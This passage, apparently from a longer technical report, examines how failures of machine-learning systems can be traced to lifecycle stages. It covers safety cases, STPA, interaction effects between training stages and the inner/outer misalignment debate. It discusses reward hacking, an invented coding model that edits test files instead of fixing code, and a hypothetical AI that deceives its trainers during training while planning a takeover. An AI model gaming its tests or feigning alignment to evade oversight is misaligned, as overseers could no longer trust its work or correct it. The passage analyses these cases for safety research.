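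Suresh and Guttag allow for several sources of harm in one application. An investigator can therefore list two harms, each with its own source, but the framework does not cover a single harm that requires both sources. Their hiring example also treats a failed repair as evidence of where a harm originated, which would have misled the team whose chatbot had two faults.

### Safety cases

Safety engineers have a stronger reason to keep records, because they must convince other people that a system is safe before anyone relies on it. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) surveys methods for producing evidence of safety at each of four stages: data management, model learning, model verification and model deployment.

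The University of York's AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a fuller procedure. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) puts two stages before those four, one to define the scope of the safety claim and one to translate safety requirements into terms a developer can use. The result is a safety case, a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for an emergency brake that detects pedestrians, counts 34 evidence documents in AMLAS.

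Several of these documents would help an investigator, including the data generation log and the model development log, where developers record the reasons for their decisions. A separate team tests the finished model on data the developers never see, because developers who saw it might fix only those cases and leave the general weakness in place. Reward hacking raises much the same concern about models.

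AMLAS also has a demanding check for gaps in the data. In its example of a system that reads road signs, 43 kinds of sign, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction give 16,856 combinations. The team looks for combinations without examples, such as a half-hidden 40 mph sign in light rain early in the morning, and has to explain why each gap is acceptable. In CoinRun, a table of coin positions would have shown every example in the same column. But the check covers only the kinds of variation listed in the safety requirements, so somebody would have had to think of coin position and list it there first.

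AMLAS addresses effects between stages with a "feedback and iterate" thread that connects all six. If images in bright sunlight cause most of the errors, for example, the team goes back and collects more of them. Hawkins and colleagues admit that test results often do not show how to change a model, and suggest that the development log may help. They justify the thread on the grounds that one stage uses another's products. That reasoning covers faults that pass from one stage to the next, but not two sound choices that fail together. They also focus mainly on learning from fixed, labeled examples, so AMLAS has no reward function to record.

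*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts the procedure to reinforcement learning as AMLAS-RL. It assigns the reward function to the model learning stage, where developers write it and enter it in the development log. There is no fixed dataset, so during data management developers produce a training plan and two test plans instead. The training plan describes the situations the agent will practice in. If the plan stated that the coin is always at the far right, a reviewer could at least question it.

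The worked example is a simulated delivery vehicle. It must reach its destination before its energy runs out in at least 60 percent of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and hit an obstacle in at most 10 percent of missions. The reward at each step is

R = β(D₋₁ − D) − c

where D₋₁ and D are the distances to the destination before and after the step, β is a scaling factor, and c is a penalty of 0.1 for being in an unsafe zone or 10 for a collision. Imrie and colleagues print the penalties as negative numbers and then subtract them, which taken literally would reward collisions. The vehicle's behavior suggests that this is only a slip on the page. Still, it is the kind of fault that a reader can catch only if someone has written the reward down.

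The tests have a less obvious fault. The requirement limits the time in unsafe zones, but the developers checked the average over 1,000 trials, which was 15.94 steps. The average can be below 20 even if many missions spend far more than 20 steps in those zones. The test is therefore a poor check of the requirement, even though both are documented.

The separate verification team then ran 250 trials that started close to the obstacle. Only 57.6 percent reached the destination, and the average time in unsafe zones rose to 23.48 steps. Imrie and colleagues advise a return to data management to reconsider the training and test plans. They may well be right, because random starting positions give the vehicle little practice near obstacles. But the reward could also have contributed. It penalizes one collision as much as 100 steps in an unsafe zone, so training favors long detours through those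 zones whenever an obstacle is near. Retraining with a different plan, then a different penalty, then both would distinguish between these explanations, but the example ends before that test.

Imrie and colleagues mention reward hacking at three stages. During model learning, it may indicate that the safety requirements lacked detail. During verification, the team should design scenarios that expose it. During deployment, a log of the system's actions may show it, for instance when a vehicle always drives in reverse and endangers its cargo. They therefore come close to distinguishing where a failure originates from where it is detected. They also acknowledge that the stages overlap, because the reward chosen in model learning affects which situations the agent explores, and therefore the data that an earlier stage was supposed to settle. They leave this overlap to future work.

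### The ISO standard and lifecycles for language models

ISO/IEC 5338, published in December 2023, is the international standard for the lifecycle of AI systems. It adapts two general standards for systems and software and adds processes specific to AI (ISO/IEC, 2023). It describes processes that organizations can apply during the lifecycle, rather than one sequence of stages. A reward function could plausibly belong to the process for system requirements, the one for design or the one for AI data engineering, so the standard does little to locate a failure in it. The standard is more helpful for keeping records. A catalog summary of *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — AI system life cycle processes* (ISO/IEC, 2023) lists continuous validation, the management of models whose performance declines, and configuration control, which means tracking which versions of the components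 belong together. Configuration control would help when a prototype and its rewritten version process data differently, as could happen at ING.

Lifecycles written for language models have more specific stages, but they don't always separate the steps an investigator needs to distinguish. *Software Engineering for Large Language Models* (Rao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses six phases: requirements, dataset construction, development and enhancement, testing, deployment, and maintenance. Pretraining and fine-tuning both belong to development and enhancement, and their datasets both belong to dataset construction. If a model learned how test files work during pretraining and became willing to edit them during fine-tuning, this lifecycle would place both contributions in the same phase. The paper does discuss catastrophic forgetting, in which fine-tuning destroys abilities the model learned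 earlier, but it treats this effect between training stages as a difficulty of fine-tuning.

*Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025) lists 19 separate stages for a study of security threats. Pretraining is stage 7, fine-tuning is stage 8, and "alignment" by reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback is stage 9. Evaluation, attempts to break the model, monitoring, and incident response each have their own stage. For its own analysis, however, the paper reduces the list to five phases, and evaluation and monitoring no longer appear separately.

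The label on stage 9 could mislead an investigator into thinking that alignment failures come only from alignment training. Having more stages makes it easier to say where a contribution to a failure came from, but it does not show how the contributions combined.

Publications from 2025 and 2026 divide the lifecycle into different stages. *GenAIOps for GenAI Model-Agility* (2025) extends CRISP-ML(Q) to applications that use a language model, and separates development of the initial version from development of new versions. This suits a company that expects to replace its model, but it leaves out the model's own training. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, separates data acquisition, pretraining, fine-tuning, preference tuning and inference (the use of the finished model). *The Gold in Bias* (2026) puts fine-tuning, prompt design and reinforcement learning from human feedback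 in a single stage. That seems too coarse for locating faults, since a team can undo a bad prompt in a minute but may have to retrain a model to undo a bad reward. Developers' descriptions of their own models may be more useful. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes stages that each start from the previous checkpoint, with test results feeding into later training.

*AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (Bao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to describing a joint fault. Developers often discard training examples on which annotators disagree, treating the disagreement as noise. They also combine several values into one reward, so a high score for helpfulness can hide a serious breach of safety. If evaluation averages over disagreement too, the test cannot show what the training data left out. Each of these choices looks routine. Bao and colleagues tested four models on 91 prompts that involved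 conflicting values, disagreement or missing information, and judged that only 13.7 percent of the responses handled these properly. This pilot study used synthetic prompts, so it illustrates a gap in ordinary tests but does not show which stage produced the gap.

### FMEA and STPA

A lifecycle model can also borrow a method for finding hazards, such as failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). As Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) describe it in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, a team lists the functions of a system or the steps of a process and asks how each could fail. For each failure, the team identifies the effect, the cause and the controls that might detect it. It then scores severity, likelihood and detection from 1 to 10, multiplies the three scores, and deals with the highest results first. A high detection score usually means that a failure is hard to detect. Rismani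 and colleagues describe the opposite scale, which would make easily detected failures look more dangerous.

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) fits a lifecycle model easily, because the stages can serve as the list of steps. A row for the coding environment might list the failure "the model edits the test file", with a severity of 8, a likelihood of 3 and a detection score of 7, which multiply to 168. However, FMEA relies on someone imagining how the parts interact. An engineer who considers the file by itself could reasonably give it a low score, because a writable file is harmless unless editing it increases the reward. A colleague who scores the reward by itself may assume that the file is locked.

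System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) begins with the whole system. *RL-STPA* (2026), which adapts the method to reinforcement learning, explains that STPA treats accidents as results of inadequate control rather than chains of broken components. Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw the control structure, which shows who or what controls each process and what feedback the controllers receive. Controllers can be people, teams, programs or language-model agents, according to *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025). Finally, analysts identify control actions that could be unsafe and work out scenarios that could lead to them.

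This can capture a problem that no single component has. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) analyzes the hazard of safeguards that do not match a deployed model's capabilities or autonomy. The safeguards may have been adequate for last year's model, and the new model may work as its developers hoped. The paper proposes a constraint that the system must detect a mismatch and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict what the model can do. The bank needed a similar rule for customers unlike those in its training data.

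Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 practitioners from six companies about both methods between June and August 2022. The participants worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning, and only two were engineers. The interviewer introduced each method in about five minutes, using a car tire as the example for FMEA and a new surgical technique for STPA, and then discussed it for ten. Participants strongly agreed that the methods would bring useful structure to their work, which they described as improvised in many places.

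One researcher suggested using the steps of development, from building the dataset to deployment, as the rows of an FMEA, which would link the analysis directly to a lifecycle model. Another objected that a large model's functions are spread throughout it, so "the boundaries are not there anymore". Participants also doubted that either method would work for a language model with no defined application.

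STPA seemed more foreign to participants. A research scientist said that colleagues tend to think in a line, where X causes Y and Y causes Z, and want to intervene at one of those points instead of considering all the connections. This habit suits a chart of stages and would make joint causes easy to miss. Participants also found it hard to draw a control structure for a model or decide where to set its boundary.

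These were first impressions from people without training in safety engineering, and nobody used either method on a real failure. Participants also ran out of time for the loss scenarios, the STPA step for identifying causes. Rismani and colleagues therefore have good evidence that practitioners wanted more structure, but not that the methods would have helped them find a fault.

### A control loop for training with a reward model

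Training with a reward model is a good example for STPA because it already has a controller and feedback. The terms below follow *From Silos to Systems* (2024), in which a controller has a way of making decisions and a "process model", its working assumptions about what it controls.

| Part of the analysis | Training with a reward model |
|---|---|
| Loss to prevent | Users act on persuasive but wrong answers |
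| Hazard | Training makes such answers more likely |
| Controller | The training algorithm, which the team configures and can stop |
| Controlled process | The language model |
| Control action | An update that makes high-scoring answers more likely |
| Feedback | The reward model's scores |
| Process model | The assumption that a higher score means a better answer |
| Outer loop | The team checks samples with experts, then retrains the reward model, stops or continues |

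An unsafe control action consists of an action and the context that makes it unsafe. Here, the algorithm reinforces an answer when the reward model scores it highly but a careful expert would reject it. In the outer loop, the team may also act unsafely by failing to retrain the reward model after the language model's answers have changed, or by continuing training after scores have diverged from expert judgments.

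In one loss scenario, people compare answers from the fine-tuned model, and the reward model learns to predict their choices accurately. Reinforcement learning then moves the language model toward answers that are longer and more confident than most of the ones people compared. The reward model is unreliable on these answers and gives some wrong ones high scores. The team takes the rising scores for progress. The reward model was accurate on its own test data and the algorithm worked as intended, but together they made the answers worse. A suitable constraint would be to have experts check fresh samples at set intervals and to pause training when the scores stop matching their judgments.

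STPA represents this interaction more naturally than a list of stages does. But it produces possible scenarios, and finding out which one occurred still takes an experiment or good logs. The loop also describes control while training is running, so pretraining appears only as context. An analyst who starts the diagram at reinforcement learning could easily leave pretraining out.

The table below shows where a team using each document could record the three test cases, and what the document provides for monitoring. Some entries require interpretation, particularly for documents that never mention rewards. A route back to an earlier stage does not count as a record of a cross-stage effect, because it shows where a team may go next but doesn't show what combined to cause the failure.

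| Model or method | Reward design | Goal ambiguity | Cross-stage effects | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRISP-DM | Success criteria in business understanding | Data quality report | No specific entry; routes back | Monitoring plan |
| CRISP-ML(Q) | Success criteria; training objective in modeling | Checks for spurious correlations | Comparison of incoming and training data | Separate phase |
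| Six sources of harm | Measurement bias | Representation bias, roughly | Several sources allowed; no entry for their interaction | No separate stage |
| Four-stage assurance lifecycle | Model learning | Data management | No specific entry | Within deployment |
| AMLAS | None; the focus is on labeled data | Data requirements and checks for gaps | "Feedback and iterate" thread; no specific entry | Log of erroneous behavior |
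| AMLAS-RL | Model development log | Training plan | Reward's effect on data acknowledged, left to future work | Log of sequences of behavior |
| ISO/IEC 5338 | Requirements, design or data engineering | Data engineering | Traceability and configuration control | Continuous validation |
| Six-phase language-model lifecycle | Requirements or development | Dataset construction | Forgetting discussed under fine-tuning | Operations and maintenance |
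| 19-stage lifecycle | Stage 9, alignment by feedback | Data stages or evaluation | No specific entry | Stage 15 |
| FMEA added to a lifecycle | A row for the reward | A row for the training data | Only if someone writes the combination into a row | Detection controls |
| STPA added to a lifecycle | Feedback and process model | Context of an unsafe action | Loss scenarios | Feedback loops |

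## The argument that some failures belong to no single stage

Most of the extended process models have no specific entry for an effect that spans two stages. This omission matters because some failures do not divide into a part due to pretraining and a part due to fine-tuning, so an investigator could not find such a division even with perfect records.

### Training as a chain

In a chain of training stages, each stage receives a model and returns a changed one. Write M₀ for the untrained model, and T₁, T₂ and T₃ for pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The finished model is

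M₃ = T₃(T₂(T₁(M₀)))

Fine-tuning therefore acts on the pretrained model, T₁(M₀), and the same demonstrations may change one pretrained model a great deal and another hardly at all. We can say what fine-tuning did only for a particular starting model.

This alone does not make the stages inseparable. If fine-tuning lowered the failure rate by two percentage points whatever model it started from, the effects of the stages would be additive, and an investigator could attribute a two-point reduction to fine-tuning. An *interaction* can be measured as a departure from additivity, which is the difference between the joint effect of two changes and the sum of their separate effects.

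Medical researchers measure interactions in factorial trials, which give patients one treatment, another, both or neither. Let p₁₁ be the response rate with both treatments, p₁₀ and p₀₁ the rates with only one of them, and p₀₀ the rate with neither. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* defines the interaction on the additive scale as

p₁₁ − p₁₀ − p₀₁ + p₀₀

If the result is zero, the effects simply add up.

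### An invented example

In a hypothetical example, a developer trains a coding model four times and measures how often it edits the test file instead of fixing the program. The pretraining text is either clean or full of forum posts by programmers who boast about cheating their tests. The fine-tuning safety data either covers test files or omits them.

| | Complete safety data | Gap in safety data |
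|---|---|---|
| Clean pretraining text | 1% | 4% |
| Flawed pretraining text | 3% | 40% |

The flawed text alone adds 2 percentage points to the failure rate, and the gap alone adds 3. If these effects were additive, the model with both flaws would fail 6 percent of the time. It fails 40 percent of the time, so the interaction adds 40 − 6 = 34 points. The forum posts may teach the model the trick, which complete safety data would have suppressed. Without the posts, the gap would do little harm because the model would rarely try the trick.

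Suppose the developer wants to know which flaw caused the 39-point difference between the worst model and the best. Cleaning the text lowers the rate from 40 to 4 percent, which removes 36 points, or 92 percent of the difference. Closing the gap lowers it from 40 to 3 percent, which removes 37 points, or 95 percent. Both results are correct, but they add up to 73 points, 34 more than the actual difference, because each includes the whole interaction. A team that ran only the first test would attribute nearly all of the failure to pretraining, and a team that ran only the second would attribute nearly all of it to fine-tuning.

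The size of an interaction depends on the scale. On the multiplicative scale, the flawed text triples the failure rate and the gap quadruples it, so without an interaction the two together would produce a rate of 12 percent. The observed 40 percent is still more than three times that. But if the observed rate had been 12 percent, the interaction would have been 6 points on the additive scale and zero on the multiplicative one.

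If two factors each change the failure rate on their own, they must interact on the additive scale, the multiplicative scale, or both. Having no interaction on either scale would require (p₁₀ − p₀₀)(p₀₁ − p₀₀) = 0, which means that at least one factor has no effect alone. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* makes the same point about factors in disease. Saying that two training stages "interact" is therefore not very informative without saying by how much and on which scale.

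*Assessing Additive Interactions between Protective Factors* describes the additive scale, which corresponds to numbers of cases, as more relevant for deciding where to intervene. Over 1,000 tasks, closing the gap prevents 370 edited test files if the pretraining text is flawed, but only 30 if it is clean.

Measurements on real training runs are harder to get, but *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that, in a small synthetic setup, the pretraining mix changed how widely later misalignment on a hard task spread.

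### Ways to divide the points

Epidemiologists are familiar with causes whose shares add up to more than 100 percent. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* gives the example of deaths from esophageal cancer, for which a 2017 study attributed 39.1 percent to smoking, 31.8 percent to alcohol, 19.0 percent to a diet low in fruit, 18.6 percent to high body mass and 7.3 percent to chewing tobacco. These shares add up to 115.8 percent, even without other causes, because a death that required both smoking and drinking, for example, counts toward both.

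*Educational note*, an article on types of causes, describes a model Rothman proposed in 1976, in which several "component causes" may be sufficient for a disease only when they act together. The bank's failure with new customers followed this pattern.

People who need shares that add up to the whole often use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. As *Explaining a series of models by propagating Shapley values* describes it, each player receives the average of what they add over every order in which the players could join. With two flaws there are two orders:

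- If the flawed text comes first, it adds 2 points and the gap then adds 37.
- If the gap comes first, it adds 3 points and the flawed text then adds 36.

The text's share is the average of 2 and 36, which is 19. The gap's share is the average of 3 and 37, which is 20. Together they make 39.

*A Balanced Multimodal Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Robust Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* lists four axioms that only the Shapley value satisfies. One of them, efficiency, requires the players' shares to add up to the total. In this example, the Shapley value splits the interaction in half and gives 17 points to each flaw. This may divide the total fairly, but it does not identify a cause. Neither cleaning the text nor closing the gap changes the failure rate by 19 or 20 points in any of the four models.

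Another way to divide the total is to follow the sequence of causes, as Mason and Tu (2008) do in *Partitioning the population attributable fraction for a sequential chain of effects*. This seems natural for a lifecycle model because its stages are already in order. If each flaw is assigned what it adds in the order of training, the text accounts for 2 points and the gap for 37. Pretraining's share is small only because the rule counts its effect before there is a gap for it to combine with. From the same four measurements, pretraining's share is 5 percent under this rule, 49 percent under the Shapley rule and 92 percent if it is measured by how much of the total cleaning the text would remove.

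Another option is to leave the interaction undivided. The article on esophageal cancer does this in its own calculation, which assigns 41.9 percent of deaths to the five factors separately, about 33 percent to their combinations and 25.4 percent to other causes. For the coding model, the entries would be 2 points for the text, 3 for the gap and 34 for the combination. A lifecycle model could easily include a line for the combination, but filling it in would be expensive because the developer would need all four models, two of which require a different pretraining run.

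### When blame has a clear owner

In some chains, a simple rule can identify where an error originated. *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2025) studies three language models that work in sequence. A planner proposes an answer, an executor solves the task with access to the plan, and a critic reviews the result. The error's origin is the earliest stage whose mistake no later stage repaired. The rule works because the researchers can compare each model's answer with the correct one. The same kind of check was possible for the swapped column headings at the bank.

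In ordinary software, a wrong result can often be traced to one component by checking each component separately. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (Kästner, Kang and Apel, 2021) gives the example of a tax program with one component for income, one for deductions and one for the written return. If the deductions are wrong only because the income was wrong, the fault lies with the income component, because the deductions component handled its input correctly. This reasoning depends on a specification that determines the correct output for every input.

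A contrasting example is a system of learned components that writes captions for photographs. A detector lists the objects it recognizes, a language model writes 500 sentences from the list, and a ranker picks one. For one photograph with no blender in it, the system produced "A blender sitting on top of a cake". The detector had listed a blender, but with low confidence. The language model had written an odd sentence, but from a list that should not have included a blender. The ranker had chosen that sentence despite the detector's low confidence. Each component did somewhat badly, and nobody had specified how much error each should tolerate from the others.

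Kästner and colleagues admit that specifications don't prevent every joint failure. They describe two blog plugins, one that replaces the text "[:weather:]" and one that replaces ":]" with a smiley. Each does what its author intended, but if the smiley plugin runs first, the weather plugin can't find the text it is meant to replace. Software engineers call this problem a feature interaction, and it predates machine learning.

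A training stage produces billions of parameters, which nobody can mark right or wrong as they could a sentence. A developer could still write a partial specification, such as a limit on how often a pretrained model may try to edit tests before fine-tuning starts. The team whose model exceeded the limit would then be responsible. This is a good defense of stage charts, and probably a good practice. But someone has to choose the limit, and a bad choice can let a joint failure through. If the developer in the example tolerated 5 percent and tested each flaw separately, both flaws would pass.

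### Estimates of a stage's effect

Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, make the most direct attempt to assign a model's behavior to stages. They define a stage's effect as the difference between the finished model's behavior and what it would have been if the updates in that stage had never happened:

τ = Y(1) − Y(0)

Y(1) is the observed behavior and Y(0) is the behavior without the stage. To avoid retraining, the method estimates the difference between them from a record of the training run. For each update, it takes the change in the parameters, approximates how that change carried through later updates, and calculates its effect on the final behavior. The estimate for a stage is the sum of these effects over its updates.

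They checked the estimates by retraining models without the stage in question. For small models that recognize handwritten digits, the estimates had an average correlation of 0.95 with the retraining results. For a language model trained in three stages to detect toxic comments, the correlations were 0.86, 0.98 and 0.97, and for a classifier of face photographs they were 0.55, 0.70 and 0.84. In another test, they divided the toxicity model's training into ten stages and found that skipping the three that most strengthened its reliance on words for race, gender or religion reduced that reliance. So the method can find useful places to intervene, at least in classifiers.

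However, the method cannot account for interactions between stages. Because its estimates are sums, the estimate for two stages together always equals the sum of their separate estimates. Suppose the flawed text and the gap were two sets of updates, and the method estimated each effect perfectly, at 36 and 37 points. It would then predict a 73-point reduction from removing both, when there are only 39 points to remove. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their approximation may be insufficient when higher-order effects, which include interactions, are significant.

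Early stages pose another difficulty. The bound that Zhang and colleagues prove on the error grows exponentially with the number of updates between the start of a stage and the end of training, so it is loosest for pretraining. The definition is also less useful for pretraining. Without pretraining, the model could not write programs or edit test files, so pretraining would be held responsible for almost anything the model does competently. Leaving out only the updates on the suspect text would be more informative.

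### Outer and inner misalignment

Alignment researchers have their own classification of failures, with only two categories. *Outer misalignment* means the reward or other feedback was wrong. *Inner misalignment* means the feedback was right but the system generalized badly and learned to pursue something else. Reward hacking is the usual example of the first, and goal misgeneralization of the second.

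Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, tested how well his colleagues could use this chart. He gave more than ten full-time researchers two scenarios about an AI system that writes pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program. Human programmers merge the useful ones, and each merge earns the system a reward. During training, the programmers always judge correctly.

In the first scenario, the deployed system forces people to live on farms and spend all day merging pull requests that add useless print statements. The second scenario has the same training and outcome but also describes the system's reasoning. The system noticed that it was in training and wrote useful pull requests to trick people, while already planning to take over and build the farms.

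A majority called the first scenario outer misalignment, and almost everyone called the second inner misalignment. These answers are hard to reconcile because the second scenario is the first with more detail, so anyone who finds the second clearly inner should consider the first inner or at least ambiguous. The survey was small and informal, and participants changed their minds quickly once they discussed it. Some may also have filled in the first scenario's missing details with what they thought most likely. Shah doubts this explanation, but one reader of his account said he had reasoned that way.

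Shah then considers three ways to make the distinction precise.

Failures can be classified by comparing three objectives: the ideal objective the designers have in mind, the design objective they actually use, and the revealed objective that best describes the system's behavior. A gap between the first two is outer misalignment, and a gap between the last two is inner misalignment. This works in CoinRun because the reward is code that anyone can apply to a new level. In the pull-request scenarios, the design objective could be "usefulness as a programmer judges it" or "the chance that a programmer clicks merge". These match throughout training but diverge on the farms, and nobody decided which one the reward was. A commenter added that a reward the system would have received outside its training can't have influenced the trained system, so it is an odd basis for explaining the failure. The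 same objection applies to the simple test of how the training reward would score the bad behavior.

Failures can be classified by feedback and generalization. A failure is outer if the feedback on the actual training data was bad, and inner if the feedback was good but the system still behaved badly later. The classification then depends on what counts as good feedback. If good feedback means rewarding good pull requests and no others, both scenarios are inner. If it means rewarding good pull requests written for good reasons, the second scenario becomes outer, because the programmers rewarded a trick, and the first is ambiguous.

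Classifying by root cause assigns a failure to whichever factor primarily caused it, either incorrect rewards or inductive biases (a training method's tendencies to favor some solutions over others that fit the data equally well). Shah finds this approach more intuitive but hard to make precise, because there is often no single root cause.

He concludes that researchers should stop using the terms to sort arbitrary failures, though he accepts that some cases, including CoinRun, are clear.

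The root-cause version comes from Richard Ngo's *Outer vs inner misalignment* (2022), which already concedes that both factors contribute to everything a system does. Ngo suggests measuring how much the training rewards would have to change to prevent the misbehavior. The failure is outer if correcting a few data points is enough, and inner if even large corrections would hardly help. This is an improvement because researchers could in principle carry out the measurement, but it measures how easy one kind of repair is. In the coding example, a small addition to the safety data removes 37 points, and the measurement's result would be the same whether or not cleaning the pretraining text also removed 36.

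Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, defends the distinction when the reward in training depends only on the system's external behavior. He calls a failure outer if the system did the wrong thing and was rewarded anyway, and inner if it did the right thing for the wrong reasons and was rewarded. Both pull-request scenarios are then inner failures, because the programmers never rewarded a bad pull request. Byrnes agrees that the terms stop being meaningful once the reward also depends on the system's internal reasoning.

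Byrnes's definition is consistent and resolves the quiz. Shah replies that it amounts to the second method with one meaning of "good feedback" fixed in advance, and that real cases will be mixtures. A large training run will probably contain both some faulty rewards and some behavior that generalizes badly. Someone would have to decide how many faulty rewards make the failure outer, and Byrnes's definition doesn't give a number.

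*On the Confusion between Inner and Outer Misalignment* proposes settling such cases with an agreement, much like a software specification, that defines in advance which responsibilities belong to the reward and which to the training process. Suppose a question-answering system kidnaps people so that they will ask it easy questions. The reward designers could have penalized kidnapping, or one could expect the training process to produce a system that avoids it without being told. The agreement identifies who should have prevented the failure, which is useful for managing a project, but a different agreement would identify someone else without changing any fact about the training.

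*Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem* (2023), a notice from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, summarizes a more radical objection by Alex Turner. He argues against first capturing what people want in an objective and then making a system care only about that objective, because he thinks each step adds an unnecessary difficulty or assumption. If he is right, the distinction between inner and outer alignment is doubtful even as a way to divide the work.

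The dispute gives reason to doubt that a more detailed chart would settle such disagreements. Shah's participants disagreed even though they were specialists choosing between only two categories, and the scenarios included facts about the training that no real investigator would know for certain.

### Older versions of the problem

Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google described much of this difficulty before large language models existed. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), they summarized it as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". If the values of one input change, the model may rely differently on all its other inputs. The paper extends the principle to learning settings, sampling methods and data selection.

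One of their examples is the correction cascade. A team has a model for one problem and needs to solve a slightly different one, so it trains a second model to correct the first model's output. Another team later adds a model to correct the second model's output. Eventually the models become entangled, like the ones Amershi and colleagues later studied at Microsoft. Post-training somewhat resembles this because it adjusts an existing model, though it changes the model itself instead of adding another.

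The slogan is stronger than the argument requires. A change can affect everything and still have additive effects, which an investigator could separate with enough measurements. Sculley and colleagues were writing about the cost of maintaining systems, and they recommend remedies such as isolating models and monitoring changes in predictions. Their paper shows why it is hard to improve one part of a system in isolation, but it doesn't measure how often effects are not additive.

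*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) raises a different problem for stage charts. A training process is *underspecified* if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data, which comes from the same source as the training data but isn't used in training. These models may still behave differently in use, and nothing in the process selects the one that developers would prefer.

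Their simplest example is an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is how fast the disease spreads and D is how many days a person stays infectious. Early data are enough to estimate only this difference. For instance, β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 both give a growth rate of 0.2 per day. But under the standard equations, about 30 percent of the population is infectious at the peak of the first epidemic and less than 5 percent at the peak of the second. A forecaster's program could return either pair of values, depending on where it started its search.

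The same thing happens in large models. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. Their accuracy averaged 75.9 percent on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated images it averaged 19.7 percent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points.

They also pretrained the language model BERT five times with different seeds and fine-tuned each copy 20 times. All 100 models scored between 96.0 and 96.5 percent on a task of working out whom a pronoun refers to, but they relied to different degrees on stereotypes about which jobs women do. The correlation between their choices and employment statistics ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, and models from the same pretraining run tended to resemble one another. Both the pretraining seed and the fine-tuning seed affected how far a model relied on the stereotypes.

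An investigator comparing two of these models would find the same data, settings and procedure at every stage, with only the random seeds differing. CRISP-ML(Q) asks teams to record the seeds, so a good record would show this difference, but a seed is not a mistake that anyone could have avoided. It is more useful to attribute the failure to the whole process, because several stages left the behavior unspecified and the held-out test could not detect it.

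The experiment also suggests repeating the training with new seeds as a practical check. If the failure varies widely between copies, the training process probably did not fully determine the behavior. If every copy fails in the same way, a flaw in the data or reward is more likely but not certain, because the training method may consistently produce one of two goals that fit the data equally well. An agent in CoinRun, for example, might consistently learn to go right.

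Newer work suggests that increasing model size reduces some of this variation. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-word predictions of language models trained with different seeds. The predictions converged early in training, diverged sharply and then slowly converged again. Larger models regained agreement faster, and smaller models never fully regained it. The models also agreed more on common words than on rare ones. This is mildly reassuring about pretraining, though two models with nearly the same average predictions could still differ in an uncommon situation, such as having access to an editable test file.

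### The best place for repair

The best defense of stage charts is that a team can fix a failure without knowing where it started. A failure with several causes can still have one best place to repair it, and finding that place may be all the team wants.

The caption system provides evidence for this. The blender example comes from Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, who concluded that nobody could separate the three components' contributions to the error. They looked for the best repair instead. They paid people online to correct the output of one component, fed the result to the rest of the system and had people rate the new captions. Before any corrections, 57.8 percent of the captions for 1,000 images were satisfactory. Correcting the detector produced an improvement of 18 percent, the language model 3 percent and the ranker 27 percent. The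 designers had expected the detector to be the better place to start.

These trials also showed that some repairs can make captions worse. One caption described a teddy bear on top of a computer, although the picture had no computer. When people corrected the list of objects, the system produced a worse caption about a person wearing glasses and holding the bear. The language model apparently assigned a low probability to a bear wearing glasses, so it added a person who was not in the picture. A team that traced the original error to the detector and fixed it there would have made this caption worse.

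The same approach works for the invented coding model. Cleaning the pretraining text and closing the gap in the safety data are almost equally effective, but cleaning the text means repeating the most expensive stage of training. The developer should therefore close the gap, however much pretraining contributed to the failure. STPA is similarly practical, since it looks for constraints that would prevent a loss. A lifecycle model can help by listing the stages where a repair is possible and what would have to be redone after each repair.

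For training stages, though, testing the candidates is harder than it was for captions. People can correct a list of objects by hand, but they can't correct a model's parameters that way, so a trial repair usually means more training. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) notes that intervening late in pretraining may let developers try again without starting over, so each trial would need less training.

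The easiest repair may also fail to last. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) compared models that learned to reflect on safety only in post-training with models that learned it in both pretraining and post-training. Further fine-tuning quickly erased the behavior in the first group, but the behavior was more robust in the second. The best stage for repair therefore depends partly on what happens to a model after the last stage of the developer's lifecycle. A company that keeps control of its model might reasonably repair it in post-training, while one that releases the parameters for others to fine-tune might have to begin earlier.

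Some failures have no single best place. The chatbot's wrong answer is an example, because either of its two faults was enough to produce it. Nushi and colleagues note that detecting such cases requires testing repairs together. Suppose the coding model failed 40 percent of the time with both flaws, 39 percent with only the flawed text, 38 percent with only the gap and 1 percent with neither. The interaction would be 40 − 39 − 38 + 1 = −36 points. Cleaning the text alone would remove 2 points and closing the gap alone would remove 1, but doing both would remove 39.

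## Reward hacking and goal misgeneralization in small experiments

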